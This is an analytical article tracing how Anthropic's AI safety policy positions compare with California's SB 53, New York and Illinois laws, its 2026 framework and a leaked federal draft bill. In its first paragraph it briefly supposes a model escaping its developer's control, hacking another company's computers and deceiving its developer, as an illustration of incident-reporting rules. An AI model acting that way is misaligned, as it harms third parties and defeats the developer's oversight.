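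Anthropic got the 15-day deadline it had asked for on reporting incidents, except that a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. For example, if a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer would usually have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, or if the damage was enormous.

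The whistleblower section is a compromise. It protects reports of violations and also warnings about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. That is broader than Anthropic had wanted. But the section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer who discovered the same danger would have to rely on the Labor Code's general protections. The legislature removed contractors from the section, as Anthropic had asked in 2024.

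SB 53 requires no audits. An earlier version would have required them starting in 2030, but Assembly committee staff list their removal among the changes made to address opposition. Anthropic had never asked the legislature to drop SB 1047's audits. By then Anthropic supported SB 53, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups were still asking for changes or opposing the bill.

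SB 53 deals with the other requests mostly by leaving the subject out:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| 4. Delete uniform pricing | No pricing rules |
| 5. Delete customer checks | No duties for cloud companies |
| 7. Expect less of test procedures | Developers publish summaries of their risk assessments; outsiders need not be able to repeat the tests |
| 8. Fix the testing catch-22 | No ban on using an untested model; outside evaluation does not count as deployment |
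| 9. Remove perjury | No sworn certificate |
| 10. Exclude military use; drop the catch-all | Excludes lawful federal activity and has no catch-all |
| 13. Set a new fine-tuning threshold | No dollar threshold; fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 operations |
| 14. Replace deletion with "full securing" | Neither one; the state can only seek fines |

SB 53 satisfies eleven of the fifteen requests and partly satisfies three, those on the agency, whistleblowers and fine-tuning. If a partly satisfied request counts as half, as before, SB 53 scores 12.5 out of 15, up from 8.5 for SB 1047.

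### The missing liability clause

The liability clause is the only request that SB 53 does not address. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

Suppose two developers each fail to test a model for biological weapons risk. The first had promised in its published framework to test every model, while the second's framework was too vague to include such a promise. The state can fine the first developer up to $1 million but probably can't fine the second, though their models may be equally dangerous.

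If an attacker then used either model to kill thousands of people, victims could sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves existing law in place, and they could cite the developer's framework as evidence. SB 1047's four factors would have required a court to consider how good the framework was and how it compared with those of other developers, but SB 53 does not. The second developer's vagueness would have counted against it under SB 1047, at least if its competitors had been more careful.

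SB 53 adopted Anthropic's proposal to let companies write their own plans, but left out the part meant to make those plans good. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had warned Newsom about the risk of poor plans.

Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and its announcement did not mention the missing clause. It suggested three improvements, all in the opposite direction from its 2024 requests. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules.

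### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic had opposed the same deadline in California. On whistleblowers, New York went further in Anthropic's direction than Anthropic had asked. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

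Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, which neither California nor New York does. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. This largely avoids Anthropic's concern about SB 1047's auditors judging reasonable care. The audits make it harder for a developer to ignore its plan, without requiring it to improve the plan.

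Anthropic supported both states' measures despite the 72-hour deadline and the audits. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists them among the transparency laws that the company helped pass.

### How Anthropic remembers SB 1047

In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the new bill's disclosure requirements with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This criticism is much harsher than Amodei's August 2024 letter to Newsom, in which he wrote that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs and described safety and security protocols as flexible.

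Both judgments can be right, since a bill can be too prescriptive and still be better than nothing. The enrolled text still had detailed requirements for safety and security protocols. But the criticism that the bill was too prescriptive fits the July text better than the version Newsom vetoed, and someone who read only the 2025 announcement would not guess that Anthropic had come close to supporting SB 1047.

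Amodei was more balanced in a footnote to the June 2026 essay, where he wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" about the bill. He explained that when Anthropic set itself a fixed list of safety requirements, requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. This is a clearer version of the July letter's argument against writing detailed requirements into law.

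He also wrote that Anthropic had concluded that transparency was the right approach at the time. That accurately describes its position in 2025, but in July 2024 the company had also wanted liability.

### Two years on

In August 2024, Amodei thought that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. He called for them 22 months later, in his June 2026 essay, where he proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Tests by qualified third parties would be mandatory, and the government could block models that present unacceptable risks.

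But Amodei did not argue that best practices had matured, which had been his condition in 2024. In the detailed framework that accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Amodei argued instead that the danger had grown, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the proposals, says the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year.

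Anthropic later wanted binding rules while the science was still immature, which weakens the 2024 argument that the state should hold back until the science matured. Amodei answers that in 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By 2026 he could name four areas to test: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse.

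The framework reverses several of the 2024 requests:

| | July 2024 letter | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, which an agency could only raise | 10^25 operations, for companies with large AI revenue or research budgets |
| Regulator | Eliminate the proposed agency | An agency that can seek penalties |
| Inadequate safeguards, before any harm | No enforcement unless catastrophe is imminent | Possible fines and bans on releasing more models |
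| Outside evaluation | No request | Required within six months of enactment |
| Whistleblowers | Employees only | Employees and contractors |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 15 days |

Anthropic was still wary of regulators. It offered policymakers several ways to limit the agency, such as making it go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. If it couldn't use its own assessment, the agency would have to rely on specific violations, such as a developer releasing a model that the developer or an outside evaluator had found to pose a significant catastrophic risk.

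On liability, Anthropic mostly defended existing law. In April 2026 it opposed Illinois's SB 3444, a bill backed by OpenAI that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety plan. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official who called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It could have protected a developer even if its plan was thin, a weakness that Anthropic's 2024 clause would have counted against the developer. The June framework likewise rejects any immunity for companies that comply with federal rules, but the duties it proposes for developers do not include the 2024 clause on the quality of their plans.

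In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators, but its rules on blocking models are closer to the July 2024 letter than to the June framework. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would likewise have let the state act against a company that was honest and followed its own plan only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

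In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047's amendments in 2024, said that getting a court order to block a model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

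The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should not do this unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft's evaluation and blocking rules look weaker. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.
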